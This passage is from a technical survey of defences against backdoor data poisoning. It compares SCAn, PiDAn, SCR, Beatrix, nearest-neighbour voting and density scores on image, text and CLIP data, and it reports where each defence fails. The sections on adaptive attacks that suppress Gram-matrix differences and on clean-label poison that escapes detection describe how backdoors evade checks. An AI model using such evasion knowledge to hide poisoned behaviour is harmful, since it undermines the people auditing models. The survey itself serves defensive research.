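SCAn needs more clean data to detect attacks with several target classes. With clean data equal to 1% of the dataset, it began to miss poisoned classes when there were eight or more triggers, each with its own target class. Detecting attacks on 21 of the 43 traffic-sign classes required 18%. Once more than half the classes contain poison, the median no longer describes a clean class, and more clean data cannot make it a valid basis for comparison.

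A defender cannot reuse one network's $S_e$ for another. Tang and colleagues trained 100 networks on the same data, changing only the random initial weights. The difference between two networks' matrices was typically about as large as the matrices themselves.

### Later tests of both methods

Most of these results concern whole classes. To clean a training set, a defender also has to know which samples within the class to remove. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PiDAn*, measured both on GTSRB and a 20-class subset of ImageNet. They used a patch attack, a source-specific attack and a clean-label attack whose poisoned images do not visibly contain the trigger. The ranges cover all six combinations:

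| | Activation clustering (cut-off 0.10) | SCAn |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned classes found | 50–100% | 83–100% |
| Clean classes flagged | 38–62% | 4–7% |
| Poisoned samples found in the target class | 71–83% | 33–66% |
| Clean samples flagged in the target class | 7–17% | 33–52% |

With the silhouette cut-off raised to 0.15, activation clustering still found at most 3.3% of the poisoned classes. SCAn usually identified the poisoned class but did poorly at separating its poisoned samples from its clean ones. On GTSRB, it flagged a larger share of the clean samples than of the poisoned ones.

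Yang and colleagues found nearly the opposite in 2026. SCAn failed to identify the poisoned class in 13 of their 30 tests. It failed on seven of 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, and on three of nine on each of CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). When it did identify the class, it found 90% to 100% of the poison and flagged almost no clean samples.

On all three datasets, SCAn failed to detect the source-specific attack it was designed to catch. On CIFAR-10, that attack used 1,000 poisoned images, the same number as in Tang and colleagues' tests, where SCAn made almost no errors. Yang and colleagues used a larger network and gave SCAn 300 clean images rather than 1,000. Either change might explain the failure, although Tang and colleagues' check with 0.3% clean data suggests that 300 images should have been enough.

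SCAn also did poorly in two other tests. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) adapted it to find poisoned training images. The adapted version selected many clean images on CIFAR-10 and identified the poisoned class only on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* reports that SCAn found 40% of the poisoned classes against one attack on ImageNet that used sample-specific triggers.

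Because SCAn's results are so uneven, its failure to flag a class is not strong evidence that the class is clean. If it flags a class, the defender still needs to check the split, for instance by looking at the images in the smaller group.

### When classes vary in different ways

SCAn's central assumption is plausible for faces and road signs, since photographs of any face vary in pose and expression, and photographs of any road sign vary in angle, lighting and blur. It is less plausible for general photographs. Photographs of deer differ in the animals' antlers and whether they stand in snow, while photographs of planes differ in whether the plane is on a runway or in the sky.

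Suppose that, in the two-dimensional example, one clean class has a variance of 5 along axis 2, while the others have a variance of 1. Splitting that class in half gives $J \approx 3{,}180$, almost the same as for the poisoned class, so SCAn would raise a false alarm. If many classes differed like this, the MAD would also rise, and a poisoned class might no longer look extreme.

Tang and colleagues saw a mild form of this in MegaFace. Classes that contained photographs of the same person as a baby and as an adult had a higher $J_t^*$ than other clean classes, though still far lower than that of the poisoned classes.

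The failures on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation but do not prove it. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet also contain very different kinds of object, and SCAn failed less often there. Those datasets have smaller classes, so the same amount of poison takes up more of the target class. Poisoning 1% of CIFAR-100 takes 500 images, the same as the number of clean images in a class. More classes also make the median and MAD more reliable. No test has varied the within-class differences while holding these other factors fixed.

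### Removing what clean samples can explain

Another way to decompose a representation is to subtract the part that clean data account for and look for a pattern in what remains. Wang and colleagues do this in PiDAn with a linear subspace, the set of all weighted sums of a few chosen directions. They assume that clean and poisoned samples lie near different subspaces, even when they do not form separate clusters.

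The defender centres the representations with clean test data, scales them to unit length and finds the top $k$ principal directions of the class, enough to cover 95% of its variance. These mostly describe the clean samples. Let the columns of $P$ be these directions and the columns of $X$ be the samples. PiDAn then finds the vector $a$, with one weight per sample and a length of one, that maximises

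$$a^\top X^\top (I - PP^\top)\,X\,a .$$

Samples whose remainders point in the same direction get similar weights. For each class, PiDAn tests whether two Gaussians fit the weights better than one. It then compares the results across classes, as SCAn does, and uses 2-means to split the weights in any class it flags.

The optimal weights are proportional to the samples' projections onto the strongest direction left after removing the top $k$. PiDAn is therefore close to plain SVD with the leading directions discarded. Discarding them helps when they mostly capture ordinary variation, but it would remove the poison signal if the poison dominated one of them.

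In the tests above, PiDAn found between 95% and 99% of the poisoned samples and flagged between 3% and 13% of the clean ones in the target class. It took 124 seconds on the ImageNet subset, while SCAn took 11.2 hours. But in that subset the attacker had added 400 poisoned images to a class of 800. When there were only 5% as many poisoned images as clean ones, the class's anomaly index was about 2, below the cut-off of 3.

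Sparse autoencoders offer another way to decompose a language model's representations. They rewrite each representation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Work from 2026, such as *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, has used them to rank suspicious features rather than to score training samples.

The newest method that does score them is SCR, which Yang and colleagues published in November 2026. It does not assume that all classes vary alike. Instead, it uses clean samples of the same class, 30 by default, to explain each suspect sample separately. Let $c_1, \dots, c_m$ be the representations of these clean samples. For a suspect sample $r_i$, SCR finds the weights that minimise

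$$\Big\|r_i - \sum_j \alpha_j c_j\Big\|^2 + \lambda\|\alpha\|^2, \qquad \alpha_j \ge 0,\quad \sum_j \alpha_j = 1 .$$

The second term discourages the method from relying on only one or two clean samples. The residual is whatever the weighted average fails to reproduce. A weighted average of clean deer in snow can approximate another deer in snow, so the snow leaves little residual. If no clean deer has the trigger, no weighted average of them can easily reproduce its effect.

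A large residual may only mean that the clean samples do not cover some ordinary kind of deer. SCR therefore looks for a shift that many residuals share. For each class, it fits a mixture of two Gaussians to the residuals, one centred at zero and the other at an unknown shift $u$. It flags a class if the length of $u$ is more than ten MADs above the median for all classes. Within that class, it projects each residual onto $u$ and flags the samples that score above a cut-off. It sets the cut-off from the clean samples, reconstructing each from the others.

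In all 30 tests, SCR found at least 98% of the poison. The average false positive rate was 2.0% on CIFAR-10, 0.4% on CIFAR-100 and 0.2% on Tiny ImageNet. Against the source-specific attack, it found at least 99.8% of the poison on each dataset, though on CIFAR-10 it also flagged 5.9% of the clean images. It flagged nothing in the unpoisoned versions of the three datasets.

Yang and colleagues also replaced parts of the method to see which ones mattered. These are the average shares of the poison that each version found:

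| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCR | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Subtract the mean of the clean samples instead | 90.5% | 77.5% | 44.4% |
| Subtract the nearest clean sample instead | 18.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Score by the length of the residual | 70.2% | 16.0% | 25.5% |

Subtracting only the class mean, which like SCAn treats everything else as variation, left much of the poison undetected on the two datasets with more classes. This is the best evidence so far that a single identity vector per class leaves too much ordinary variation in the remainder. Comparing the classes is just as important. When SCR filtered every class without comparing them, it flagged between 47% and 63% of all clean samples.

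The developers ran these tests themselves, and every attack had a single target class. Like SCAn, SCR compares each class with the median, so it could fail if an attacker poisoned most of the classes. It also needs trusted samples from every class, a total of 6,000 images for Tiny ImageNet.

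## Comparing correlations between channels with Gram matrices

A convolutional layer produces a stack of grids called activation maps. Each map belongs to one channel and records how strongly one filter responds at each position in the image. A common way to turn these maps into a single vector is to average each one. The averages show how strongly each filter responded overall, but not which filters responded in the same places. A Gram matrix keeps that information. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses Gram matrices in Beatrix, a detector aimed mainly at sample-specific triggers.

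### Two inputs with the same averages

Suppose a layer has two channels and three positions, and two inputs produce these activations:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input A | 1, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Input B | 1, 2, 0 | 3, 1, 0 |

Channel 1 averages 1 and channel 2 averages 4/3 for both inputs, so a detector that sees only averages cannot tell them apart. Now put the activations in a matrix $F$ with one row per channel. The Gram matrix is $G = FF^\top$, and its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the inner product of maps $i$ and $j$:

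$$G_A = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 \\ 2 & 10 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 5 \\ 5 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal entries, which involve one channel each, are also the same for both inputs. The off-diagonal entry is 2 for A and 5 for B, because both of B's channels are active at the first position. Dividing this entry by the number of positions gives the product of the two channels' averages plus their covariance across positions. The product is 4/3 for both inputs, so the covariance is −2/3 for A and 1/3 for B.

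Beatrix also uses higher orders of the matrix. For order $p$, it raises every activation to the power $p$, takes the inner products, and then takes the $p$-th root of each entry:

$$G^{(p)} = \left(F^{p}\,(F^{p})^\top\right)^{1/p}.$$

At order 2, the off-diagonal entry is $\sqrt{4} = 2$ for A and $\sqrt{9+4} \approx 3.6$ for B. As $p$ grows, each entry approaches the largest product at any single position, which is 2 for A and 3 for B. Low orders therefore measure the total overlap between two channels, and high orders measure the overlap at the position where it is strongest.

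In this example the difference shrinks at higher orders, but sometimes the entries differ only at higher orders. For example, two channels might have a product of 1 at each of 16 positions in one input, and a product of 8 at one position, 1 at eight others and 0 elsewhere in another input. Both inputs have an order-1 entry of 16, but their order-4 entries are 2 and about 8. A small trigger that strongly activates two channels in one spot could produce the second pattern.

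### From unfamiliar images to poisoned ones

The idea comes from work on out-of-distribution inputs, which belong to none of the classes a network has learned. A network trained on CIFAR-10 might confidently label a picture of a house number as a dog. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, reasoned that the network's intermediate activations for that picture would still differ from its activations for pictures of real dogs.

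The method computes Gram matrices of orders 1 to 10 at every layer. For each class, it records the smallest and largest value of every entry across the training set. For a new image, it measures how far each entry falls outside its range, as a fraction of the nearest limit. It adds these amounts up within each layer, rescales the layer totals, and sums them to get the image's deviation. The cut-off is set so that 95% of ordinary test images score below it.

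A truck with a trigger and the label "deer" resembles the mislabelled house number, since the network reaches its answer in an unusual way in both cases. But a defender may have only a few samples believed to be clean, and some of those may be poisoned. Even one poisoned sample can widen the range between the smallest and largest values enough to hide others. Suppose four clean samples have values of 4.8, 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 for some entry, and a poisoned sample among the reference data has a value of 9. The range becomes 4.8 to 9, so another poisoned sample with a value of 9 gets a deviation of zero.

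Beatrix replaces the smallest and largest values with a range based on the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD). In this example, the median is 5.0 and the MAD is 0.1. Beatrix allows ten MADs on either side of the median, so the range is 4 to 6 and the second poisoned sample now lies well outside it. When Ma and colleagues put poisoned images among the clean reference images, Beatrix stayed much more effective than the older detector.

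### How Beatrix scores a sample

The defender needs a trained network, one chosen layer with $n$ channels, and some clean samples of each class. The first stage scores samples one at a time:

1. For each clean sample, compute the Gram matrices of orders 1 to $P$.
2. Keep the upper triangle of each matrix, including the diagonal, because the lower triangle repeats it. Join these into one vector $s$.
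3. For each class and each entry $j$, find the median and the MAD over the clean samples, and set the limits $\ell_j$ and $h_j$ at ten MADs below and above the median.
4. Compute the same vector for a suspect sample and compare it with the limits for the class that the network assigns it to:

$$\delta_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \ell_j \le s_j \le h_j \\ (\ell_j - s_j)/\ell_j & \text{if } s_j < \ell_j \\ (s_j - h_j)/h_j & \text{if } s_j > h_j. \end{cases}$$

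5. Average $\delta_j$ over all entries, and flag the sample if the result is above a cut-off.

The defender also uses the clean samples to set the cut-off. The defender holds out a fraction $1/T$ of them, computes the limits from the rest, scores the held-out samples, and repeats this $T$ times. The cut-off is the 95th percentile of these scores, so it should flag about 5% of clean samples.

With 512 channels, the upper triangle has $512 \times 513/2 = 131{,}328$ entries, so the vector for four orders has 525,312. A covariance matrix for that many entries would contain about 138 billion distinct numbers, too many to estimate from a few dozen images. Beatrix therefore models each entry separately. Ma and colleagues argue that this loses little, because the entries already describe how the channels vary together.

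For Gaussian data, ten MADs equals about 6.7 standard deviations, so a typical clean sample should have few entries outside the limits. A poisoned sample gets a high score if its trigger pushes many entries slightly past the limits or a few entries far past them.

### Testing whether a class holds one group or two

With a cut-off at the 95th percentile, the first stage flags some samples in every class, even those without poison. To find the target class, the second stage splits each class into flagged and unflagged samples and tests whether the two groups come from the same distribution.

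The test uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two vectors are. A common choice is

$$k(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\beta\,\|x-y\|^2\right),$$

which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. Let $K_{PP}$ and $K_{QQ}$ be the average similarity within each group, and $K_{PQ}$ the average similarity between the groups. The statistic, called regularised maximum mean discrepancy, is

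$$R = (1-\lambda_P)\,K_{PP} + (1-\lambda_Q)\,K_{QQ} - 2K_{PQ}.$$

If both $\lambda$ terms are zero, this is the ordinary discrepancy, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive when they differ. The $\lambda$ terms improve the test when the groups are small or very unequal in size, as they usually are here.

SCAn also tests for two groups, but it assumes that they differ only in their means. The kernel test can detect groups that differ in spread or shape even if their means are the same. The defender then compares the classes as in SCAn, with the same cut-off of 7.39.

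Ma and colleagues give a reason to avoid the Gaussian model that SCAn and SPECTRE rely on. They ran the Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard check for whether data are Gaussian, on the features of a network with a sample-specific backdoor. About 60% of the features failed at the 95% confidence level, compared with the roughly 5% expected if the features were Gaussian. The assumption is therefore false, but it may not harm detection, since SCAn relies on it and still performed well on fixed triggers.

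Putting the Gaussian assumption back into Beatrix is a better test of the harm it does. Ma and colleagues did this by replacing the kernel test with a distance that assumes Gaussian groups, then ran both versions on sample-specific backdoors. The score for identifying poisoned classes fell from 91.1% to 75.0% on GTSRB and from 90.9% to 15.4% on CIFAR-10, although the CIFAR-10 figure comes from only ten networks.

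### Results on sample-specific triggers

The main sample-specific attack that Ma and colleagues tested worked on 98.5% to 99.7% of triggered inputs across four datasets. When an image carried a trigger made for a different image, the networks still classified it correctly at least 81% of the time. The defender had 30 clean images per class.

The next table shows F1 scores for finding poisoned classes. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall, the share of poisoned classes that a method flags, and precision, the share of flagged classes that are poisoned.

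| Method | GTSRB, sample-specific | CIFAR-10, sample-specific | GTSRB, fixed | CIFAR-10, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 11.1% | 42.1% | 92.5% | 79.1% |
| SCAn | 36.9% | 47.1% | 96.2% | 91.4% |
| MNTD | 69.4% | 60.4% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| Beatrix | 91.1% | 90.9% | 96.8% | 92.7% |

Beatrix and SCAn perform almost equally well on fixed triggers, but Beatrix does much better on sample-specific ones. Ma and colleagues tested this on GTSRB, which has 43 classes, by training 43 networks, each with a different target class. This gave 43 poisoned classes and 1,806 clean ones. Beatrix found 41 of the poisoned classes and wrongly flagged six clean ones. SCAn found 19 and wrongly flagged 41. Activation clustering found 32 but wrongly flagged around 500.

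The paper's abstract compares Beatrix's F1 score of 91.1% with 36.9% for the state of the art, which is SCAn's score, and leaves out MNTD's 69.4%. MNTD is a classifier trained on many clean and backdoored models to judge a whole model, so it does not identify which class or sample is poisoned. Its score is also hard to compare with the others because Ma and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, where flagging every model would already give an F1 of 67%.

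Beatrix can also check single inputs. In tests where half the inputs were triggered, it detected 99.8% of the triggered ones on GTSRB and 99.0% on CIFAR-10. The precision figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 0.2% and 5% of clean inputs, respectively. Against another sample-specific attack, SSBA (also called ISSBA), it identified the target class in 17 of 20 ImageNet networks and flagged no clean classes.

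*Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the main attack among those in which the attacker poisons the dataset and also controls training. These results are therefore most relevant to someone who receives a finished model from an untrusted supplier.

### Clean data, orders and other kinds of input

Ma and colleagues found that Beatrix still identified the target class with eight clean images per class instead of 30. It also worked when up to 16% of the clean images, or five out of 30, were poisoned. With fewer than eight images per class, it becomes unreliable. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) describes a test on face photographs with only five clean images per class, where the results for whole classes did not fit the pattern seen on two other datasets. On those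 datasets, with 30 clean images per class, Beatrix missed more than 70% of the paper's attack.

Including higher orders by raising $P$ from 1 to 9 increased the time per image from about 9 to 79 microseconds, but the false positive rate stopped improving at about $P = 4$. Ma and colleagues used four orders in the rest of their tests.

As with SCAn, the comparison across classes fails if every class is a target. The raw statistic $R$ was still larger for most of these classes than for clean classes in other networks, but a defender could use this difference only if they had a clean network of the same kind from which to measure normal values.

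Results outside images were weaker. In all three of these tests, the cut-off wrongly flagged 5% of clean inputs:

| Model | Trigger | Triggered inputs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic-comment classifier | Look-alike characters | 89.8% |
| Toxic-comment classifier | A different added sentence for each comment | 75.2% |
| Speech recogniser | A short burst of noise | 77.5% |

The comment classifier has only two classes, toxic and non-toxic, so comparing each class with the median of the others makes no sense. Ma and colleagues therefore tested only the first stage.

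An attacker who knows about Beatrix and controls training can try to remove the difference between poisoned and clean Gram matrices. In a simulation of this attack on CIFAR-10, with a cut-off that flagged 1% of clean images, the detection rate fell from 87% at the mildest setting to 14% at the strongest effective one. But the network's accuracy on clean images also fell to 69.5%, which an owner would notice. A middle setting is more worrying because detection fell to 52% while the backdoor still worked 95% of the time and accuracy was 89.8%, only three points lower than at the mildest setting. On GTSRB, detection was still 94% at the same middle setting.

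### Using Beatrix to clean a training set

The sample-level results so far are for new inputs to a trained model. As with Jebreel and colleagues' test, limits that work for these inputs may not work for samples the network has already fitted.

*ASSET* (2023) tested Beatrix against seven attacks, using 1,000 clean samples in total. Beatrix found 70.4% of the poisoned samples on average, but only 12.0% in the worst case.

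Later tests gave very different results, even for the same attack. The table shows three tests against SSBA on CIFAR-10, all with 18-layer ResNets. The second is from *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024).

| Test | Clean images per class | Poisoned share of training set | Poison found | Clean flagged |
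|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 10 | 10% | 10.3% | 8.5% |
| Zhang, Zhu and colleagues | 250 | 5% | 16.8% | 5.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | 30 | 5% | 87.9% | 3.2% |

The number of clean images cannot explain the differences, because 250 per class gave a far worse result than 30. The amount of poison should not matter much either, since the first stage compares each sample only with clean ones. The cause is more likely the choice of layer or some other implementation detail. The choice of layer made a large difference to the detectors that Jebreel and colleagues tested. A defender who wants to use Beatrix should therefore check that their implementation detects samples they have poisoned themselves.

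SCAn found between 94% and 97% of the same poison in all three tests. It also did better than Beatrix in Yuan and colleagues' test of the attack that Ma and colleagues had studied most closely, which reverses the ranking in the original paper. On CIFAR-10, SCAn found 99.2% of that poison and Beatrix found 0.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, SCAn found 99.7% and Beatrix found 65.0%.

One possible explanation is that triggers that differ between images can still have similar effects inside the network. Yuan and colleagues measured how well clean and poisoned samples of the target class separated, using the silhouette score at the layer where it was highest. The score was 0.53 for a fixed patch, 0.50 for SSBA and 0.46 for the other sample-specific attack. Ma and colleagues had described the two groups as deeply mixed, but they based this partly on a plot of only two directions.

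The tests by Yang and colleagues are the newest and cover more attacks. Beatrix detected an average of 81.2% of the poisoned samples on CIFAR-10, 53.7% on Tiny ImageNet and 37.4% on CIFAR-100. For the SSBA attack, it detected 87.9% on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet but 6.3% on CIFAR-100.

False positives are also a practical problem. On CIFAR-10, Beatrix flagged an average of 3.9% of clean images, or about 1,900, while many of the attacks used only 500 poisoned images. A rate that high suggests the test applied the first stage to every class. A defender could flag far fewer clean images by filtering only the classes that the second stage identifies, but would miss all the poison if that stage identified the wrong class.

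The second stage can miss the target class when its samples don't form a distinct second group. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a clean-label attack whose poisoned samples largely overlap with the clean ones, even in Gram features. The target class had an anomaly index of 1.30 on CIFAR-10 and 0.53 on a 100-class image dataset, far below the cut-off of 7.39.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tried to improve Beatrix by changing the network it reads from. Across several attacks and detectors, they found that detection tended to work better when the trigger had a stronger effect on the network's neurons, with a correlation of 0.71. A defender cannot strengthen the trigger, but can train the detection network in a way that makes it respond more strongly. They used sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ low even after the worst small change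 $\epsilon$ to them:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\; \mathcal{L}(\theta+\epsilon).$$

In their measurements, the new training increased the trigger's effect on the neurons that already responded to it most. It also made clean samples of the same class vary more, so they rescaled the features with an estimate of the clean covariance, much as SPECTRE does. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average share of poisoned samples that Beatrix found rose from 13.6% to 99.1%. Most of the gain came from the training. Against a trigger blended faintly into the whole image, rescaling alone raised the rate from 5% to 27%, the new training alone to 80%, and both together to 99.8%.

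Yang and colleagues later tested the same combination and found smaller gains. They used 30 clean images per class rather than 250, and often less poison. The average detection rate rose by 31 percentage points on CIFAR-100, 24 on Tiny ImageNet and only 2 on CIFAR-10. The method flagged about 5% of clean images on all three datasets.

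## Scoring samples by their nearest neighbours

SPECTRE, SCAn and Beatrix each build a description of normal samples and flag any sample that does not fit it. A defender can instead compare each sample only with its few nearest neighbours, without assuming that the clean data follow a particular distribution.

One way to use these neighbours is to compare labels. A picture labelled "deer" is suspicious if most of its neighbours are labelled "truck". Another way is to ignore labels and measure distances, so that a sample is suspicious if its neighbours are unusually far away. This second method also works on data without classes, such as captioned images from the web.

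### A vote among the neighbours

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, proposed a vote among each training sample's nearest neighbours. The defender finds the $k$ samples whose last-hidden-layer vectors are closest to the sample's and counts their labels. The defender then removes the sample unless its own label is the most common or tied for most common.

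They designed the vote for attacks on a single test image, which use no trigger. Suppose the attacker wants a network to classify one particular frog as a ship. The poisoned images look like ships to a person and carry the label "ship", but the network's vectors for them lie close to the frog's vector. Most of the clean samples near them are therefore frogs.

Suppose there are five poisoned ships around the frog. At $k = 5$, the neighbours of each one can include the other four. "Ship" then wins by four votes to one and the image stays. At $k = 11$, at most four of the neighbours are poisoned ships, so at least seven are other samples. If those are all frogs, "frog" wins and the defender removes the image.

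With $n$ poisoned samples, each has at most $n-1$ others among its $k$ nearest neighbours, so if the rest are all frogs, the frogs are the majority once $k$ exceeds $2(n-1)$. Peri and colleagues use the slightly stricter rule $k > 2n$. Neither rule guarantees that "frog" wins the vote, because the other votes could be divided among several classes, leaving "ship" as the most common label. Peri and colleagues found that a neighbourhood usually contained only two classes.

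### Results on single-image attacks

Peri and colleagues tested the vote on CIFAR-10 against two published attacks, feature collision and convex polytope. For feature collision, they used 16 sets of 50 poisoned images and set $k$ to 5,000. For convex polytope, they used 102 sets of five poisoned images, fine-tuned an existing network on only 500 images, 50 per class, and set $k$ to 50. They counted only poison sets that worked without a defence.

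| Method | Feature collision: poison removed | Clean removed | Convex polytope: poison removed | Clean removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among neighbours | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Distance from the class mean | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |
| One-class SVM | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% |
| Random removal | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 47 of 510 | 10.0% |

A one-class SVM, a standard outlier detector, here draws a boundary around each class. The nearest-neighbour vote stopped every attack in both experiments. Distance from the class mean worked almost as well against the convex polytope attack, but it removed twice as many clean images.

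These results cover a narrow case. The poisoned images had correct-looking labels, and each set contained at most 50 of them and targeted one test image. The defender also computed the vectors with a network trained on clean data, so the network had not learned anything from the poison before the vote.

### Choosing k

The rule $k > 2n$ is hard to apply directly because a defender does not know $n$. Peri and colleagues therefore base $k$ on $N$, the number of samples in the largest class, and recommend a value between $N$ and $2N$. In the fine-tuning experiment, every attack failed on all eight network designs once $k$ was above $N$.

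Larger values of $k$ eventually remove too many clean samples. With 50 images per class, only 49 other images share a clean frog's label. At $k = 100$, at least 51 of its neighbours belong to other classes, and if they include all 50 ships, "ship" gets more votes than "frog". Test accuracy fell slightly when $k$ was above $2N$ and sharply when it was above $4N$.

Small classes cause a different problem. A few real frogs may not outvote the poisoned ships. Peri and colleagues solve this by copying the samples in each small class until it has as many as the largest class. They tested this by reducing the number of frogs while keeping $k$ at 100. The defence became less reliable below about 35 frogs without copying, but with copying it worked nearly every time, however few frogs there were.

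They shrank only the attacked image's class, not the class whose label the poison carried. If the poison has a rare label, copying multiplies it too. For example, a class of ten images, five of them poisoned, would grow to 50, with 25 poisoned copies. By the $2n$ rule, $k$ would then have to be above 50 rather than above 10.

### Detection of later single-image poison

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, tested the vote against a newer attack in the same 500-image setting. These are averages over 50 test images and eight networks:

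| $k$ | Removed, of 5 poisoned | Attack success | Removed, of 10 poisoned | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 42.5% | – | 57.8% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 20.5% | 4.3 | 49.3% |
| 4 | 3.5 | 14.8% | 3.9 | 46.8% |
| 8 | 4.8 | 1.3% | 5.7 | 31.3% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0% | 6.5 | 26.5% |
| 18 | 5.0 | 0% | 9.5 | 3.0% |
| 22 | 5.0 | 0% | 9.9 | 0.3% |

The results fit the $2n$ rule well. The vote removed nearly all the poison at $k = 10$ when there were five poisoned images, and at $k = 22$ when there were ten. A smaller $k$ was much less effective than against convex polytope. With ten poisoned images and $k = 8$, the vote removed on average 9.0 of the convex polytope images but only 5.7 of the newer ones.

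The vote also removed about 21 clean images in each case. Only about one in five of the removed images was poisoned in the first case, and one in three in the second.

Aghakhani and colleagues found two situations in which a larger $k$ helped much less. In the first, poisoned images outnumbered the clean images of the attacked image's class, and most of the poison passed the vote. In the second, the attacked image belonged to none of the classes in the training set. They tested this with pictures of flowers, which CIFAR-10 does not contain, so there were no correctly labelled flowers to outvote the poison. At $k = 50$, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time. Stopping it completely required a $k$ above 150, which removed more than 70 of the 500 images, 45 of them clean.

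### Why the vote may fail on backdoors

Neither study tested the vote on backdoors, but how it works suggests that the result depends on which network produces the vectors.

Suppose again that 500 trucks have an altered pixel and the label "deer". In a network trained on them, they often form a separate group, so a poisoned truck's nearest neighbours are mostly other poisoned trucks with the same label. Raising $k$ above 1,000 may not help, because the network has learned to classify the whole group as "deer", and the next closest samples may well be real deer, which also vote for "deer". In the single-image attacks, by contrast, the clean samples around the poison had a different label.

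An encoder that has never learned the trigger places poisoned trucks among clean ones. If 500 poisoned trucks are spread among CIFAR-10's 5,000 clean trucks, only about one in 11 nearby trucks is poisoned. The vote should therefore remove most of the poison even at a small $k$, though not clean-label poison.

### Measuring how empty the surroundings are

Distance-based scores do not use labels, so poisoned samples cannot escape detection just because their neighbours share their label. The simplest score is $d_k(q)$, the distance from a sample $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. A large value means few samples lie nearby.

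However, some clean samples also lie in sparse regions, such as photographs of rare subjects. The local outlier factor allows for this by comparing a sample's surroundings with those of its neighbours. The simplified version, SLOF, is

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)},$$

where $N_k(q)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours. If $q$ and its neighbours are equally isolated, the score is 1. If $d_k(q)$ is 4 and every neighbour has a value of 2, the score is 2.

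A ratio of distances understates the difference in density. In $m$ dimensions, the volume within a distance $r$ is proportional to $r^m$, so if the $k$-th neighbour is twice as far away, the density is lower by a factor of about $2^m$. Here $m$ is the number of independent ways in which samples in a region vary, which may be much smaller than the number of coordinates.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates $m$ from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If $F(r)$ is the probability that a sample lies within distance $r$, then

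$$\mathrm{LID} = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}.$$

For samples spread evenly in $m$ dimensions, $F(r)$ is proportional to $r^m$ and the formula gives $m$. Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) uses this number as an exponent:

$$\mathrm{DAO}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \left(\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}\right)^{\mathrm{LID}(o)}.$$

With a distance ratio of 2 and a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of 3, a neighbour contributes 8 to the average. SLOF is the special case in which every LID equals 1, so the same neighbour would contribute 2.

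### Finding backdoors in image-text data

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* tested these scores on CLIP models trained from scratch on poisoned versions of CC3M, a web dataset of captioned images. The researchers could still download 2.3 million image-caption pairs, and they poisoned 0.01% to 0.1% of them, or about 230 to 2,300. In most of the attacks, the poisoned images had a trigger and a caption about bananas.

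To score an image, they drew a random batch of 2,048 pairs and compared the image's vector with those of the other images and captions in the batch, using $k = 16$. Using batches saves time and probably also helps detection. Poisoned images lie close together and far from clean data, so across the whole dataset, the 16 nearest neighbours of a poisoned image could all be poisoned. But when 0.1% of the data is poisoned, a random batch contains only about two poisoned images, so most of the 16 neighbours must be clean and therefore far away.

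The next table shows how many clean images each score flags when the cut-off is low enough to catch 95% of the poisoned images. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

| Attack | ResNet-50, $d_k$ | ResNet-50, DAO | ViT-B/16, $d_k$ | ViT-B/16, DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.3% | 0.3% | 6.2% | 30.3% |
| Blended pattern | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.07% | 71.7% |
| Image warping (WaNet) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 4.8% | 32.5% |
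| Three triggers, each with its own target | 5.9% | 4.3% | 68.9% | 55.1% |
| Clean-label patch | 12.8% | 11.5% | 84.2% | 79.8% |
| Attack on a single image | 0.05% | 0.06% | 6.1% | 6.8% |

Detection was excellent with ResNet-50, except for the clean-label attack and the one with several targets. It was much worse with the vision transformer, where the more elaborate DAO score often did worse than plain distance. Some of these failures are explained by a weak backdoor, since the clean-label attack worked only 19% of the time on the transformer, but this doesn't account for DAO's poor result on the blended pattern, which worked 96% of the time. The researchers suggest using a ResNet-50 to clean the data and then training any other model on the remaining samples.

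For the patch attack on ResNet-50, DAO's false positive rate was 0.28%, so catching about 220 poisoned images among 2.3 million would mean flagging about 6,400 clean ones.

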